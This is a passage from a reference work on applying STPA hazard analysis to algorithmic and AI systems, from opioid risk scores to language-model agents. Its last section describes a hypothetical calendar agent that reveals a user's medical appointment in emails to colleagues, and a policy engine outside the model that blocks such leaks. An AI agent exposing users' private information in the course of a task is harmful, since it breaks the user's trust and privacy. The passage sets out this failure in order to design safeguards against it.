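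Doctors and pharmacists act on the score. A doctor may prescribe less or drop the patient, and a pharmacist may refuse to fill the prescription. They probably do not feel free to ignore a high score. *Dosing Discrimination*, a law review article, says that law enforcement agencies funded these platforms and search their data for providers to target. It also argues that the scores are probably too high for some marginalised patients, including women and racial minorities with complex pain conditions. A repost titled *Jennifer D. Oliva, JD., Discusses flaws in prescription drugs surveillance (PDMP)* quotes Professor Oliva, who doubts that clinicians rely on the scores voluntarily, since regulation leaves them little choice.

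### From thirty losses to thirteen unsafe actions

A team of five machine-learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert did the first analysis in two weeks. They had no access to the scoring software or its data, so they worked from user manuals, pharmacy procedures, legal documents and academic studies that had rebuilt similar models. They therefore call their system "notional".

Jatho and colleagues report only that involving the sociologist "paid dividends" in both case studies. They do not say what the sociologist found or changed, and their description of the facial recognition team does not include one. They warn that the result of an STPA depends on the participants' expertise much more than the result of a conventional safety analysis does. By that standard, the prescription monitoring team had a gap, because it named patients as the main stakeholders, followed by doctors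 and pharmacists, but its listed members included none of the three.

The team first wrote down about 30 losses and then grouped them into five:

- death, injury or disability;
- an unequal distribution of benefits and harms;
- social or economic injury, such as a damaged reputation;
- worse healthcare;
- patients driven into crime or unsafe treatment.

The long list also included doctors' and pharmacists' licences and their liability insurance. Neither is on the short list, although fear of losing a licence may be one reason a doctor turns a patient away.

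The team derived ten hazards from the losses, and the 2023 paper has eleven. They include prescribing too much or too little, scoring a patient too high or too low, leaking a score, and abandoning a patient. Some entries do not fit the definition of a hazard well. "Problematic/biased data" is one possible cause of a bad outcome, like brake failure in the aircraft example, and abandonment appears as both a hazard and a loss. The choice of hazards affects who gets the responsibilities. Reversing "biased data" produces a constraint on the data, which makes data scientists responsible before anyone has asked whether a doctor, a pharmacist or a state official could prevent the same loss.

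The control structure links the people who build the score with the health system that uses it. The team identified seven main control loops and analysed the two they considered most important. One covers patient care, where the score influences treatment, and the other covers the data decisions developers make before a model exists. The remaining five loops have no table of unsafe control actions, so no table covers a legislature's decision to require the score or an agency's decision to buy it.

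A machine-learning model has no conventional specification, and its behaviour comes from choices about data and training. Jatho and colleagues therefore had to devise a way to model the developers. They treated the development team as a controller and each phase of development as a process it controls. Choosing a dataset or an objective function then becomes a control action, and an analyst can ask how it might be unsafe.

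They also replaced one of the four types of unsafe action, "too long or too short", with "too much or too little", because duration means little when the action is selecting data. Questions about timing, which in 2022 had seemed of no use for development, proved useful in the facial recognition case, because a team could define the problem too late, after building the model.

The prescription analysis has 13 unsafe control actions, of which four concern the score itself and nine concern decisions about data. Three of them show how the harm could arise.

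The simplest example is a missing score. If the software has no score for a patient and displays zero, a prescriber could take this to mean low risk when the risk is unknown. The prescriber would then be acting on a wrong process model, and may prescribe too much to a patient who is susceptible to addiction.

A score that is too high can lead a doctor to refuse a patient whose pain needs treatment. The system also adds up scores across a doctor's patients, so treating several high-risk patients makes the doctor look risky too, and the doctor may turn the patient away to protect that rating. The pharmacist may do the same. The patient may then give up on the medical system and buy drugs illegally, with no doctor or pharmacist watching for an overdose. Jatho and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target.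 They suggest that analysts also look at a control relationship in reverse and ask how doctors or pharmacists might change their behaviour to influence whatever is controlling them.

The third unsafe action is choosing the wrong objective function, which the team linked to every hazard except a leaked score.

### The wrong target

People called for risk scores because opioid overdoses were killing patients. But according to Jatho and colleagues, the model's objective is to minimise drug diversion, which means the illegal distribution or abuse of prescription drugs, or their use for purposes the prescriber did not intend. Reducing diversion serves the original goal only if it also reduces deaths. It could increase them, because patients who are refused treatment may turn to the illegal market.

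National figures are inconclusive on this. Diversion and opioid prescribing fell as states adopted the programmes, while overdose deaths rose. In 2022 the authors claimed only that these trends do not refute their worry. That is about as much as the trends can support, because many other things affect the number of overdoses.

The mismatch is the best result of the case study, and the authors use it to argue that STPA revealed the problem in its first steps, whereas earlier researchers had needed substantial work to identify it. But the team chose this system because others had already identified its social and ethical risks, and drew on published research about such scores. An analyst who knows that a fault exists will find it sooner. A fairer trial would give STPA to a team that did not know what was wrong with the system, and then compare its findings with the problems discovered later.

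One health model used the cost of a patient's past care as a measure of need. Less money is spent on Black patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were. Jatho and colleagues similarly write that STPA "could" have revealed this early. Kroll and colleagues add that the developers had explicitly worried about bias and still did not see that their chosen measure concealed it. A prompt to check the objective might have helped them, but they would still have had to notice that cost was the wrong measure.

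The score's error rates make the choice of objective more serious. Jatho and colleagues cite the economist A. E. Kilby, who tested models built on the same kinds of data and features as the commercial scores. Among the 1 per cent of patients with the highest scores, only 11 per cent were people the score was meant to find, and they made up 37 per cent of all such people. Out of 10,000 patients, the model would put 100 in the top group, 89 of them wrongly, and would miss about 19 of the 30 people it was meant to find. These figures are for rebuilt models, so the vendor's own score may do better or worse.

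### Requirements that nobody has to meet yet

Jatho and colleagues say that their tables give developers a "ready made list" of requirements, but they do not write the requirements out, and in the prescription case a developer would struggle to derive them from the tables alone. The entry for choosing a dataset marks the action as hazardous when taken and lists the hazard numbers, but it omits the circumstances that make the action unsafe, which Leveson and Thomas require. Inverting the entry to produce a requirement would therefore forbid the team from choosing any dataset.

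The facial recognition tables are more useful because they include reasons. In one, failing to set thresholds for corrective action is hazardous because nobody will respond when the risk passes its limit. The corresponding requirement is that the development team set the thresholds. *STPA Applied to Health Information Systems* (2025), a slide presentation from an STPA workshop, is more specific. One unsafe action it lists is the health IT team's failure to create an alert for a patient who has been on a drug for a given time without the appropriate test. This identifies the team and the circumstances, and leaves only the length of time unspecified.

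The facial recognition case also shows why an accuracy requirement is not enough. If police ran a system that was 99.9 per cent accurate on each of New York City's roughly 5.4 million adults, it would misidentify about 5,400 of them. Even if the vendor met its accuracy target, an innocent person could be arrested because an investigator trusted a false match and a witness confirmed it without noticing the mistake.

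Two duties that follow from the prescription analysis fall at opposite extremes on the five tests. Both were derived for this reference by inverting entries in the tables.

| Test | Never display a missing score as zero | Do not let a high score leave a patient without care |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The vendor, by inference | Nobody; doctor, pharmacist and state each control a part |
| Action | Display that no score is available | Unspecified |
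| Condition or deadline | Whenever there is no score | A high score, but no threshold or time limit |
| Means | Control of the software | Clinical judgement, under pressure from ratings and police |
| Check | Test the display with an empty record | None proposed |

The vendor could accept the duty about missing scores now, because it is an ordinary software requirement apart from the need to assign it to a particular team. The duty to keep patients in care matters much more, but it fails nearly every test. A doctor can decide to treat a patient and then find that the pharmacist won't fill the prescription, even though the pharmacist may not know what the doctor has already tried. Neither may ever learn what happened to a patient they turned away, so the people who could prevent the harm don't get the feedback that would show it.

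The choice of objective is harder to divide between the public agency and its vendor. The state sets the programme's goal, and the vendor's developers then choose something that a model can learn to predict. Their algorithm is proprietary. Jatho and colleagues assign the whole choice to the developers by making the development team the controller that defines both the problem and the objective function. Developers do make the choice in practice, but this assignment understates the state's responsibility, since the state set the goal and requires doctors to use the result.

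A better arrangement would give each side a task that the other can check. For instance, the director of a state's programme could specify in the contract which outcome the score must predict, and require the vendor to report each year on how the scores compared with that outcome. If the report was late or the results were poor, the director could suspend mandatory use of the score. This is an illustration, and neither paper contains such a clause.

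Neither paper reports that a state, a pharmacy company or the vendor adopted any requirement from the analysis. The researchers were outsiders working on a notional version of the system, so no organisation had commissioned the work or agreed in advance to act on its findings.

### What Dutch officials said about responsibility

For *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector* (2024), Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues interviewed twelve Dutch professionals at ten government organisations. Six were data scientists or managers at organisations that used machine learning, and six worked for agencies that supervised its use. Dobbe co-wrote the study, which builds on his argument that system safety has lessons for AI.

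The researchers asked broad questions about the risks of machine learning and how to reduce them, then sorted the answers using Leveson's concepts, which produced 328 quotations under 51 codes. They did not carry out an STPA. The interviewees described five kinds of risk: complicated organisations, weak safety cultures, lack of knowledge, poor data and algorithms, and the complexity of the systems themselves.

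Interviewees repeatedly raised responsibility, and several insisted that only a human could be responsible for a decision made with an algorithm. They were less sure that following the normal government hierarchy would lead to the right person. One manager pointed out that ministers answered for their departments' use of data science although none had an affinity for the subject. A data scientist said that whoever is responsible for an accident should have had a chance to prevent it. Another complained of an artificial separation between IT and everything else.

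Overlapping responsibilities were also a problem. A manager at a supervisory agency described people who assume "it will probably be all right" because they know others are also responsible, while the others assume the same. Leveson and Thomas object to making safety everybody's job for this reason.

Interviewees from the supervisory agencies said that it becomes even harder to know who is accountable for a mistake when a private company helps to design the system. The company also knows less than the civil servants about the setting in which they will use the system, and can misunderstand its purpose. Agencies that keep the design in-house can still lose knowledge, because the consultants they hire take their expertise with them when they leave.

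Exchanging data between public bodies carries the same danger. One interviewee recalled a citizen who suffered a series of wrong decisions. The organisations all had to meet before they discovered that the body receiving the data had interpreted it differently from the body that issued it, even though each could have been doing its own job correctly.

Agencies often expect the civil servant who receives the model's output to catch its errors. Several interviewees doubted that this works, because people who aren't trained in how the system behaves cannot meaningfully check it. If the system seems to run well, managers may even replace experienced staff with lower-paid people.

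Delfos and colleagues take four conditions for control from Leveson, which follow the parts of the control loop: a clear goal with safety constraints, the power to act, an adequate process model, and feedback. These conditions expand on the test of means but don't determine ownership. A data scientist might meet all four without having any duty to act, while the minister who answers to parliament meets none.

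The study also draws conclusions from how little interviewees said about explicit safety constraints, control structures that run from legislators down to operators, and the tendency of systems to become riskier while nothing goes wrong. This is weaker evidence than their complaints, because the interviewees were not experts in system safety and the opening questions did not ask about these concepts. The researchers had also started their coding from the theory they were testing, which made it hard for answers to contradict the theory. The complaints about muddled responsibility do not depend on the theory in this way, although twelve interviewees are too few to show how common the problem is.

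*Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026) also supports the point about constraints. It followed a public-sector machine-learning pipeline for 15 months and found that the project had requirements but nobody had written them down. A duty in such a project may well have an owner who understands it, but a new colleague, an auditor or a vendor would have no way to find out what it is. TU Delft's article on the interview study, *How system safety can make Machine Learning systems safer*, advises officials to decide in advance which accidents they want to prevent.

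### The childcare benefit scandal

The childcare benefit scandal, the best-known Dutch case, shows how unclear responsibilities can harm citizens. The tax authority wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters. In *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe applied STPA to the authority's processes and identified three mechanisms that safety engineers already knew from other fields.

The first was overlapping control. Several divisions could add and change risk signals in a central database, each following its own standards. Caseworkers could not tell who had registered or altered a signal, or whether anybody had acted on it. As each division changed its procedures separately, the data and the decisions that relied on it got worse.

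The authority kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Once a person was on the list, risk models flagged any signal about them and sent it to a caseworker. Until 2019 the authority also used data from the list to train and test those models. This created a feedback loop in which suspicion led to more scrutiny and a greater chance of an incorrect finding of fraud. People stayed on the list for an average of 4.8 years.

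The last mechanism involved a checkbox labelled "1x1", which tax officials used to mark cases that needed further assessment, including those of people who had unknowingly filed a faulty return. Caseworkers at the national debt collection centre had been told something different, and believed that a tick meant verified fraud and that it removed a person's right to a payment plan suited to their circumstances.

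Those caseworkers followed the rules when they refused the plan, given the information they had. Somebody could have prevented the mistake with little work by writing down what the tick meant, telling the collection centre, and checking that its staff had understood. Enbergs and colleagues explain the misunderstanding but don't identify who should have done this. Their analysis is short and, like a CAST analysis, looks back at a known scandal, so it shows that the method can describe such a failure but not that the method would have caught it beforehand.

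Supervisors share the duty to catch such failures. The Dutch parliament made the Data Protection Authority the country's "algorithm watchdog", but Delfos and colleagues note that parliament did not extend the authority's mandate, which still came from data protection law. Its legal powers therefore covered only part of the work of overseeing public algorithms. Other auditors and supervisors had also published reports on government algorithms, and it remained unclear how they divided the work.

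The nearest thing to evidence of adoption is Dobbe's own statement, in the biographical note to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), that his results informed the development of this watchdog, as well as environmental assessments in the EU's AI Act. He does not name a safety requirement that the authority adopted.

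## Text-to-image models, and what practitioners said about the method

Jatho and colleagues represented the developers as a single team when they applied STPA to prescription risk scores. Large AI companies divide that work among several teams, and a safety requirement can get lost between them. Shalaleh Rismani, who worked on the 2022 prescription study, has examined this problem with colleagues from McGill University, Google Research and elsewhere. They interviewed practitioners about their approaches to managing risk and tried STPA on image generators.

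### Two methods applied to an image generator

A text-to-image model generates pictures from a written description. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) studied companies' public demos of these models. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who had built or evaluated the models or managed the release of a demo. Like the prescription study, their analysis describes a plausible system rather than one company's product.

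They compared STPA with an older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). An analyst using FMEA goes through the parts of a system or the steps of a process and asks how each could fail, what would cause the failure, what effect it would have, and how somebody would notice. The analyst then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and ranks the failures by the product of the three scores.

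The researchers applied both methods at three stages. In data preparation, engineers filter source data to make a training set. In integration, they combine the image model with one filter for users' prompts and another for the images it generates. In use, a film-maker generates images for a storyboard to show a client. The possible losses were the same at every stage: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. Rismani led the analyses and spent 10 to 12 hours applying each method to each stage.

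The control structure for integration has two human controllers. A responsible ML (machine learning) team, which deals with social and ethical risks, designs the two filters and sets their thresholds, which determine how readily they block something. A product team sets the image model's parameters and limits what it can generate. The researchers identified 16 unsafe control actions at this stage, including these five:

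| Controller | Control action | How it becomes unsafe | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible ML team | Set the prompt filter's threshold | Nobody updates it for this product | No image, or an unsafe one |
| Responsible ML team | Design a new prompt filter | It is not ready when the product is released | An unsafe image |
| Responsible ML team | Design a new prompt filter | It blocks most of the prompts users want | No image |
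| Product team | Set the model's parameters | The settings produce poor images | An image that does not match the prompt |
| Product team | Limit what the model can generate | Users can't create the images they want | No image |

### What each method found

Across the three stages, each method produced 47 entries, although the researchers did not try to make the lists complete. Some findings overlapped. For example, both methods showed that a filter meant to remove non-English text from the training data could also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so the finished model might be unable to depict what artists from those groups describe.

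STPA also found problems in how people work together. During data preparation, the responsible ML team might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to build the filters. During integration, the product team might set the wrong limits on the image model because it never sees the image filter's results. During use, the client might not tell the film-maker in time what the video is for.

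FMEA came close to identifying the problem of late requirements. One entry describes sensitive data entering the training set because there was no requirement to filter it. STPA traces the missing requirement further back, to the team that should have issued it and the team that was waiting for it.

Rismani and colleagues do not identify any failure that only FMEA found, but FMEA was better for setting priorities. Having no filter for sensitive data scored 80 (10 for severity, 4 for likelihood and 2 for difficulty of detection). A filter with the wrong threshold, which let some sensitive data through, scored 315 because the researchers judged it more likely and harder to notice. STPA does not rank its findings, so a team with time to fix only one of these would need another way to choose. However, the scores are rough judgements on scales borrowed from the car industry.

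The same person led both analyses using the same material, so ideas from one could carry over to the other. Only a controlled comparison could separate the method's effect from the analyst's. The published results are also hard to check. The appendix repeats the list of unsafe actions for integration where it should list the 22 for data preparation, and the tables for the use stage refer to a fourth hazard that the text never defines.

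### Which team has to act

Rismani and colleagues attribute each unsafe control action to a specific controller, rather than leaving the hazards with "the developer". They write that STPA also produced safety requirements but do not list them, so the reader has to derive them by inverting the unsafe control actions. For example, if the responsible ML team can cause a hazard by sending its requirements too late, it has a duty to send them in time, though the analysis does not specify how early that is.

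The FMEA tables are more explicit, because one column describes how somebody would detect each failure. The model development team would catch a missing filter by checking, before training starts, that the data has been filtered. This entry includes an owner, an action and a deadline, so it is closer than the printed STPA entries to a duty someone could be given. But for the use stage, the same column contains only "User testing/reporting", with nobody assigned.

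How an analyst groups people also affects who is blamed for a delay. At the data stage, lawyers supplied privacy and intellectual property requirements to the other teams. The control structure leaves the lawyers out, and the researchers assume that the responsible ML team identifies the legal considerations. If the lawyers were late, the delay would appear in the diagram as a delay by the responsible ML team.

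### How thirty practitioners managed risk in 2022

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies between June and August 2022. Eleven were researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers. Most worked for large multinational companies and lived in North America.

The practitioners had no shared definition of the risks they managed. Some looked for harms to users or society, while others looked for breaches of human rights or of the company's own AI principles. They usually began by reading about related technologies and brainstorming what could go wrong. Engineers tested models, for example by comparing performance across groups of people, and managers reviewed how product teams worked. After a launch, the practitioners had no rigorous way to find harms that users, journalists or outside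 auditors hadn't reported.

Four of the six companies had formal ethics review teams or programmes, but where review was optional, teams adopted it unevenly. It was unclear who was responsible for what. One product manager asked whether the research team or the product managers should make sure the data for adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) was representative. An ethics analyst pointed out that the people who assess a component may have no power to act on what they find. A programme manager described teams that had to decide for themselves what was fair enough, and worried, "If I'm wrong, am I liable?"

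These accounts make the gaps in the text-to-image analysis more believable, since practitioners described similar problems in their own companies. Dutch officials told Delfos and colleagues much the same.

### What would help or hinder STPA

The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with the participants for about ten minutes. Their opinions are therefore first impressions. They welcomed the structure both methods would bring to their work. They liked that STPA starts with what stakeholders could lose and considers a model together with the people and systems around it.

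The practitioners expected a lack of expertise to be an obstacle. Many already knew methods resembling FMEA, but STPA was unfamiliar, and one product manager thought companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person". A research scientist said it was very difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire machine-learning system. STPA requires such a model in its second step, so the method could expose this difficulty but could also stall at that step.

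A research manager described having a month to create a dataset for adversarial testing and little opportunity to reflect on the team's own biases. Some fixes that reviewers recommended could take months or years, and product teams' priorities helped decide which ones went ahead.

Incentives made this worse because companies rewarded research teams for publishing and product teams for launching products, and a risk assessment could delay both. Ethicists and social scientists often found the problems, but they were outside the product teams and had to persuade others to fix them. A control structure could show that these reviewers lacked authority, but only management could give it to them.

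Participants also doubted that either method would work for a general-purpose model with no single use. The text-to-image study avoids this problem by covering only one use, a film-maker with a storyboard, which makes the analysis manageable but leaves out other uses of the same demo.

### What changed in the later work

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) turned STPA into a guideline for AI called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), which they have since revised. It includes templates and a worked example in terms that machine-learning staff would recognise, which addresses the request for a simpler method. Besides the image generator, the researchers studied two medical systems, one that warns of sepsis in premature babies and one that adjusts insulin doses.

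The guideline accounts for changes in who or what is in control. The sepsis software is meant to advise a doctor, but it becomes a controller if the hospital requires doctors to follow its warnings. PHASE also adds a type of loss scenario in which a model's capabilities change, perhaps after retraining, and the existing safeguards no longer match them.

In the image generator case, PHASE traces requirements from one role to the next. A responsible AI analyst advises the product manager on requirements for the data, and the product manager passes them to the data scientists. The data scientists give the analyst no feedback, so the analyst can't see whether the data they prepared met the requirements. Rismani and colleagues suggest that the company may need a procedure for approving data quality. In one of their loss scenarios, pressure to launch also leaves the analyst without time to review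 the data before release.

The researchers claim that PHASE creates "traceable accountability chains". If a doctor misdiagnoses a baby after a misleading warning, an analyst can trace the error to missing training data, a badly trained model or a doctor who misunderstood the warning. This is useful when several teams could each blame another. But the guideline doesn't cover writing safety requirements, so it doesn't tell anyone what to do.

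The guideline's worked example concerns COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. In the example, a judge enters the wrong information, and one explanation is that the software gives no feedback on the quality of the judge's input. The obvious requirement is that the company behind COMPAS add a check, but PHASE ends without having the user write that requirement.

Rismani and colleagues piloted PHASE with graduate students and introduced it at academic workshops and tutorials. These trials could show whether people understood the instructions, but students who find a hazard do not have to delay a product launch. The researchers acknowledge that a lack of incentives and resources could prevent companies from adopting the method.

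The group has continued to work on measuring hazards. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) connects evaluations of AI ethics to system attributes, hazards and harms. Interest in system safety has also grown more widely. Dobbe, a co-author of PHASE, welcomed the International AI Safety Report's mention of system safety approaches in 2025, though the mention does not show that companies use them.

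### A duty split between two teams

In the text-to-image study, keeping the prompt filter suitable for the product involves two teams. The STPA table lists the risk that the responsible ML team fails to update the filter's threshold. In the FMEA table, the product team monitors user complaints to find out whether the filter has become outdated. Neither table includes a way for those complaints to reach the responsible ML team, so the product team can learn that the filter is failing without the team that can change it being told.

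The middle column below shows the results of the five tests for this duty as it stands in the study. The right-hand column is an example, written for this reference, of how a company could give the duty a single owner.

| Test | As the study leaves it | With a single owner |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Split between the two teams | The head of the responsible ML team |
| Action | Update the threshold, with no standard to meet | Keep both kinds of filtering error within written limits |
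| Condition or deadline | None set for the threshold | Before each release, and within a set number of days after complaints rise |
| Means | One team controls the filter; the other receives complaints | Control of the filter, access to complaints, staff time and power to delay a release |
| Check | The product team monitors complaints | An engineer outside both teams tests the filter and reports to the executive above them |

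Rismani and colleagues describe a filter's performance using two kinds of error: false positives, which block something harmless, and false negatives, which let something harmful through. The written limits need to cover both, because the responsible ML team could otherwise prevent unsafe images by blocking nearly everything, which would harm users and the product team.

The product manager could be the owner, since the product team already receives the complaints, but this may create a conflict of interest. The interviews suggest that companies judge product teams by their launches, so the product manager would have a reason to accept a weak filter when the release date was close. Uber's head of operations faced a similar conflict before the Tempe crash.

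Giving the duty to the head of the responsible ML team avoids that conflict, but only if the company also gives them the power to delay a release, which reviewers in the interviews often lacked. The product team would still have the smaller duty of passing on complaints by a fixed day each week. If the two teams disagreed about a release, the executive above them would have to decide and record the reason.

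## Language-model applications and agents that use tools

The prompt filter in the image-generator study was a separate program, so a team could set its threshold. Applying a rule to a trained model is harder. In the aircraft example, the autobrake must not brake during a normal takeoff (constraint C-2), and a programmer can write that condition into the BSCU's code and test it. A neural network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. Developers can train or instruct a network to follow a rule, but they can't point to the place where the rule takes effect or show that it always will.

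### A safety filter around a neural network

Engineers commonly deal with this by putting the rule in a separate, simpler component that checks the network's commands. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues applied STPA to a hypothetical flight test of this design in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022). A neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a lead aircraft flown by a human. The network would learn by trial and error in simulation, with rewards for good flying and penalties for bad. Conventional testing of such a controller could take hundreds of billions of hours.

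The separate component is a filter between the network and the aircraft's controls, an approach known as run-time assurance. The filter has two limits to enforce: the wingman must keep a minimum distance from the lead, and it must stay inside the test range. A command that respects both limits passes through unchanged. Otherwise the filter substitutes the closest command that does respect them:

minimise ‖u_desired − u‖², subject to BCᵢ(x, u) ≥ 0 for every limit i

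u_desired is the network's command, u is the command the aircraft receives, and x is the aircraft's current state. Each BC is a barrier constraint, a condition that a command must meet to keep the aircraft within one of the limits.

A wingman can be far enough away and still be closing too fast to avoid a collision, so the filter has to check more than the present distance. It uses a safety margin, h, defined so that while h is zero or more, some available command can keep it that way. The barrier constraint is ḣ + α(h) ≥ 0, where ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes and α is an increasing function that equals zero when h does. This lets the margin shrink quickly while it is large, more slowly as it gets small, and not at all once it reaches zero. If α(h) were 0.1h, for example, a margin of 500 feet could shrink by at most 50 feet per second, and a margin of 50 feet by at most 5.

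Hobbs and colleagues could then write requirements for the filter that they could not have written for the network. If the network's command would break the minimum separation, the filter must correct it. The correction must not overstress the aircraft or the pilot, and the filter must act only when necessary. If the filter fails to correct a command because of an error, it must alert the pilot and send a signal that hands over control automatically. This works only for errors the filter can detect, so a safety pilot on board the wingman also watches the flight and can take over at any time.

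The filter's guarantee also depends on accurate position reports, which it uses to calculate separation. The lead aircraft could send a wrong report, so Hobbs and colleagues require both aircraft to check whether the reported values are reasonable.

Hobbs and colleagues would use some rules, which they call soft safety constraints, to train the network, but the filter does not enforce them. For example, within 500 feet of the lead, the wingman should stay at least 50 feet behind its tail and fly below it so that the safety pilot can see it. The safety pilot decides whether a breach is serious enough to intervene, and must know that the filter offers no protection against such breaches.

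This safety pilot would be in a better position than the operator in Tempe. The cockpit shows whether the filter is on, off or intervening, whereas Uber's car gave no alert when it began withholding the brakes. A second crew member runs the tests, so the pilot doesn't have to. But the design is a plan for a scripted daytime flight, and it works because engineers can measure separation as a distance. Many of the things people want from a language model, such as discretion about someone's health, can't be measured this way.

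### Mistakes made before deployment

A filter can stop a dangerous command without correcting what led a neural network to produce it. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine-learning components, most often self-driving vehicles. Only two modelled how people developed the system as well as how it operated. None modelled the inside of a component, so a whole neural network appeared as a single box.

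Qi and colleagues propose an extension called DeepSTPA to fill both gaps. Like Jatho and colleagues, they treat developers' decisions as control actions. They apply DeepSTPA to automatic emergency braking that uses a network trained by reinforcement learning. One unsafe action is specifying an incomplete reward function, the formula that scores the network's behaviour in training. If the developer leaves out a secondary goal, the network can learn to send the wrong braking signal. Another unsafe action is choosing the wrong training settings. An analysis limited to the finished car would include a missing brake signal but not these decisions.

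The analysis of the network's layers is less useful for assigning responsibility. According to one entry, a layer might extract too little information from an image because its settings are too coarse, but somebody has to choose those settings. The printed safety requirements are general advice, such as varying the training data and balancing exploration against the use of what the network has already learned. They don't specify who on the development team must do this or what result would be good enough.

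In their own comparison, Qi and colleagues report that DeepSTPA identifies hazards "comprehensively" and ordinary STPA only "partially", but that DeepSTPA takes more time and is more difficult. They acknowledge that it is unsurprising for DeepSTPA to find more hazards, because its diagram contains more control actions to examine. The comparison does not establish whether finding these extra hazards would prevent accidents.

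### A trail recommender and the people who update it

Developers who build an application on somebody else's language model may have no access to its training, but they can still choose the model's version and write its instructions. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, analysed these decisions in a ChatGPT-based assistant that recommends hiking trails. When a user asks for dog-friendly trails near a town, for example, the assistant requests trail data through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another) and writes a reply. As far as the researchers knew, its only safeguards were the developers' written instructions and whatever was built into ChatGPT.

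They used another language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, throughout the analysis. It helped them list 20 stakeholders, including local businesses and the organisations that manage trails, and 145 losses. From these it produced 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars. It merged the hazards into 50 under the researchers' supervision, then suggested 10 to 15 safeguards for each. The researchers decided which safeguards were worth pursuing.

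They chose three hazards to develop further: poor personalisation, no monitoring dashboard, and no way for users to withdraw consent to data collection. They did not choose a more dangerous hazard on their list, that the assistant might recommend trails in hazardous conditions. By Leveson and Thomas's definition, the missing dashboard is not a hazard, just as brake failure was not one in the aircraft example.

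The existing assistant had few controls to analyse, so Hong and colleagues first designed a control structure and then looked for weaknesses in it. In their design, data scientists control the language model by upgrading or downgrading it or changing its instructions. The researchers examined this action with a checklist of six questions. These cover the handbook's four types of unsafe control action, with separate questions for wrong timing and wrong order, and for stopping too early and continuing too long.

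One unsafe action is to upgrade the model too soon, without proper analysis. The data scientists may trust the new version's improvements and not check how it works with the API. The opposite mistake is to make a necessary change too late, because the data scientists have too much data, inadequate tools or no clear priorities. Inverting the first mistake gives a constraint that a team could follow: the data scientists must not switch to a new version until they have tested it with the trail API. This rule applies to the people who change the model, so it doesn't have to be built into the model.

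The researchers also found their initial monitoring plan naive. It provided a dashboard, but nothing ensured that an operator would look at it regularly, recognise a problem, or keep paying attention after many false alarms. They added automated alerts and a process for tracking and eliminating false ones, and called for someone to be responsible for checking in with the operator every month.

The monthly check-in has an action and a deadline, and it makes the operator answerable to someone. At Uber, managers had video of their operators but no routine for reviewing it. However, Hong and colleagues assign the check-in only to "someone" and don't specify what that person could do if the operator had stopped watching. Their position paper presents an illustrative redesign, so there is no evidence yet of how the arrangement would work in practice. They also warn that developers who rely on a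 language model for the analysis may do it superficially, and that the volume of results can make the analysis feel like bureaucratic paperwork.

### Rules that software enforces on an agent

The trail assistant mostly retrieves information. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing a tool, using it and deciding what to do next from the result. It can therefore do harm directly by sending a message or deleting a file. Hong and Kästner also co-wrote *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which proposes using STPA to derive rules for agents and enforcing those rules outside the model. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts with three tools, which list events, update an event and send an email.

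In their example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change and reveals the appointment. The listing, updating and emailing tools all work properly, so the leak resembles the accidents that led Leveson to develop STAMP, in which no part was broken. Asking for approval did not prevent the leak because the user was asked about the new time, not the contents of the email.

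A second language model could screen outgoing emails, but it might not recognise a sensitive appointment from its title, and it might block harmless messages. Screening would make leaks less likely but would not rule them out, and an attacker may need only one.

Doshi and colleagues start by identifying stakeholders and what they value, and turn those values into losses. The user values privacy, so exposing private information is a loss. Other people at the meeting value timely news of changes, so telling them late is also a loss. The researchers then look for behaviour that could cause each loss and write requirements to prevent it. REQ1 requires notifications to contain only essential event details, with no private information unless the user explicitly authorises it. REQ2 requires the agent to promptly notify everyone else attending when it changes an event.

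Software cannot reliably enforce these requirements because they still depend on judgement, so the researchers rewrite them as specifications. SPEC1 treats all details of an event as private from anyone who is not attending it, and anything derived from private information is at least as private. An email must leave out whatever is private from its recipient. Software can apply this rule just by checking whether the colleague is on the list of attendees, without having to understand that a medical appointment is sensitive.

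SPEC2 requires the agent to follow each update directly with one email to every attendee. This restricts the order in which the agent can use its tools, whereas SPEC1 restricts where information can go.

A policy engine, which is a program separate from the agent, would intercept each tool call before it took effect. It would apply rules of four kinds:

| Kind of rule | What the software does | Calendar example |
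|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses an action | Stop private data from going into an email |
| Mustlist | Requires an action | Send one email to each attendee after an update |
| Allowlist | Permits an action without asking | Send the first notification after an update |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | Include private information in an email |

The engine needs information about which data are private and what each tool can do. Many agents connect to tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but its descriptions of tools are minimal and optional. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring labels for a tool's capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and how far to trust its output. The engine could then block private data from any tool labelled as able to write to an outside system. If the label were "unsure", the engine could check with the user.

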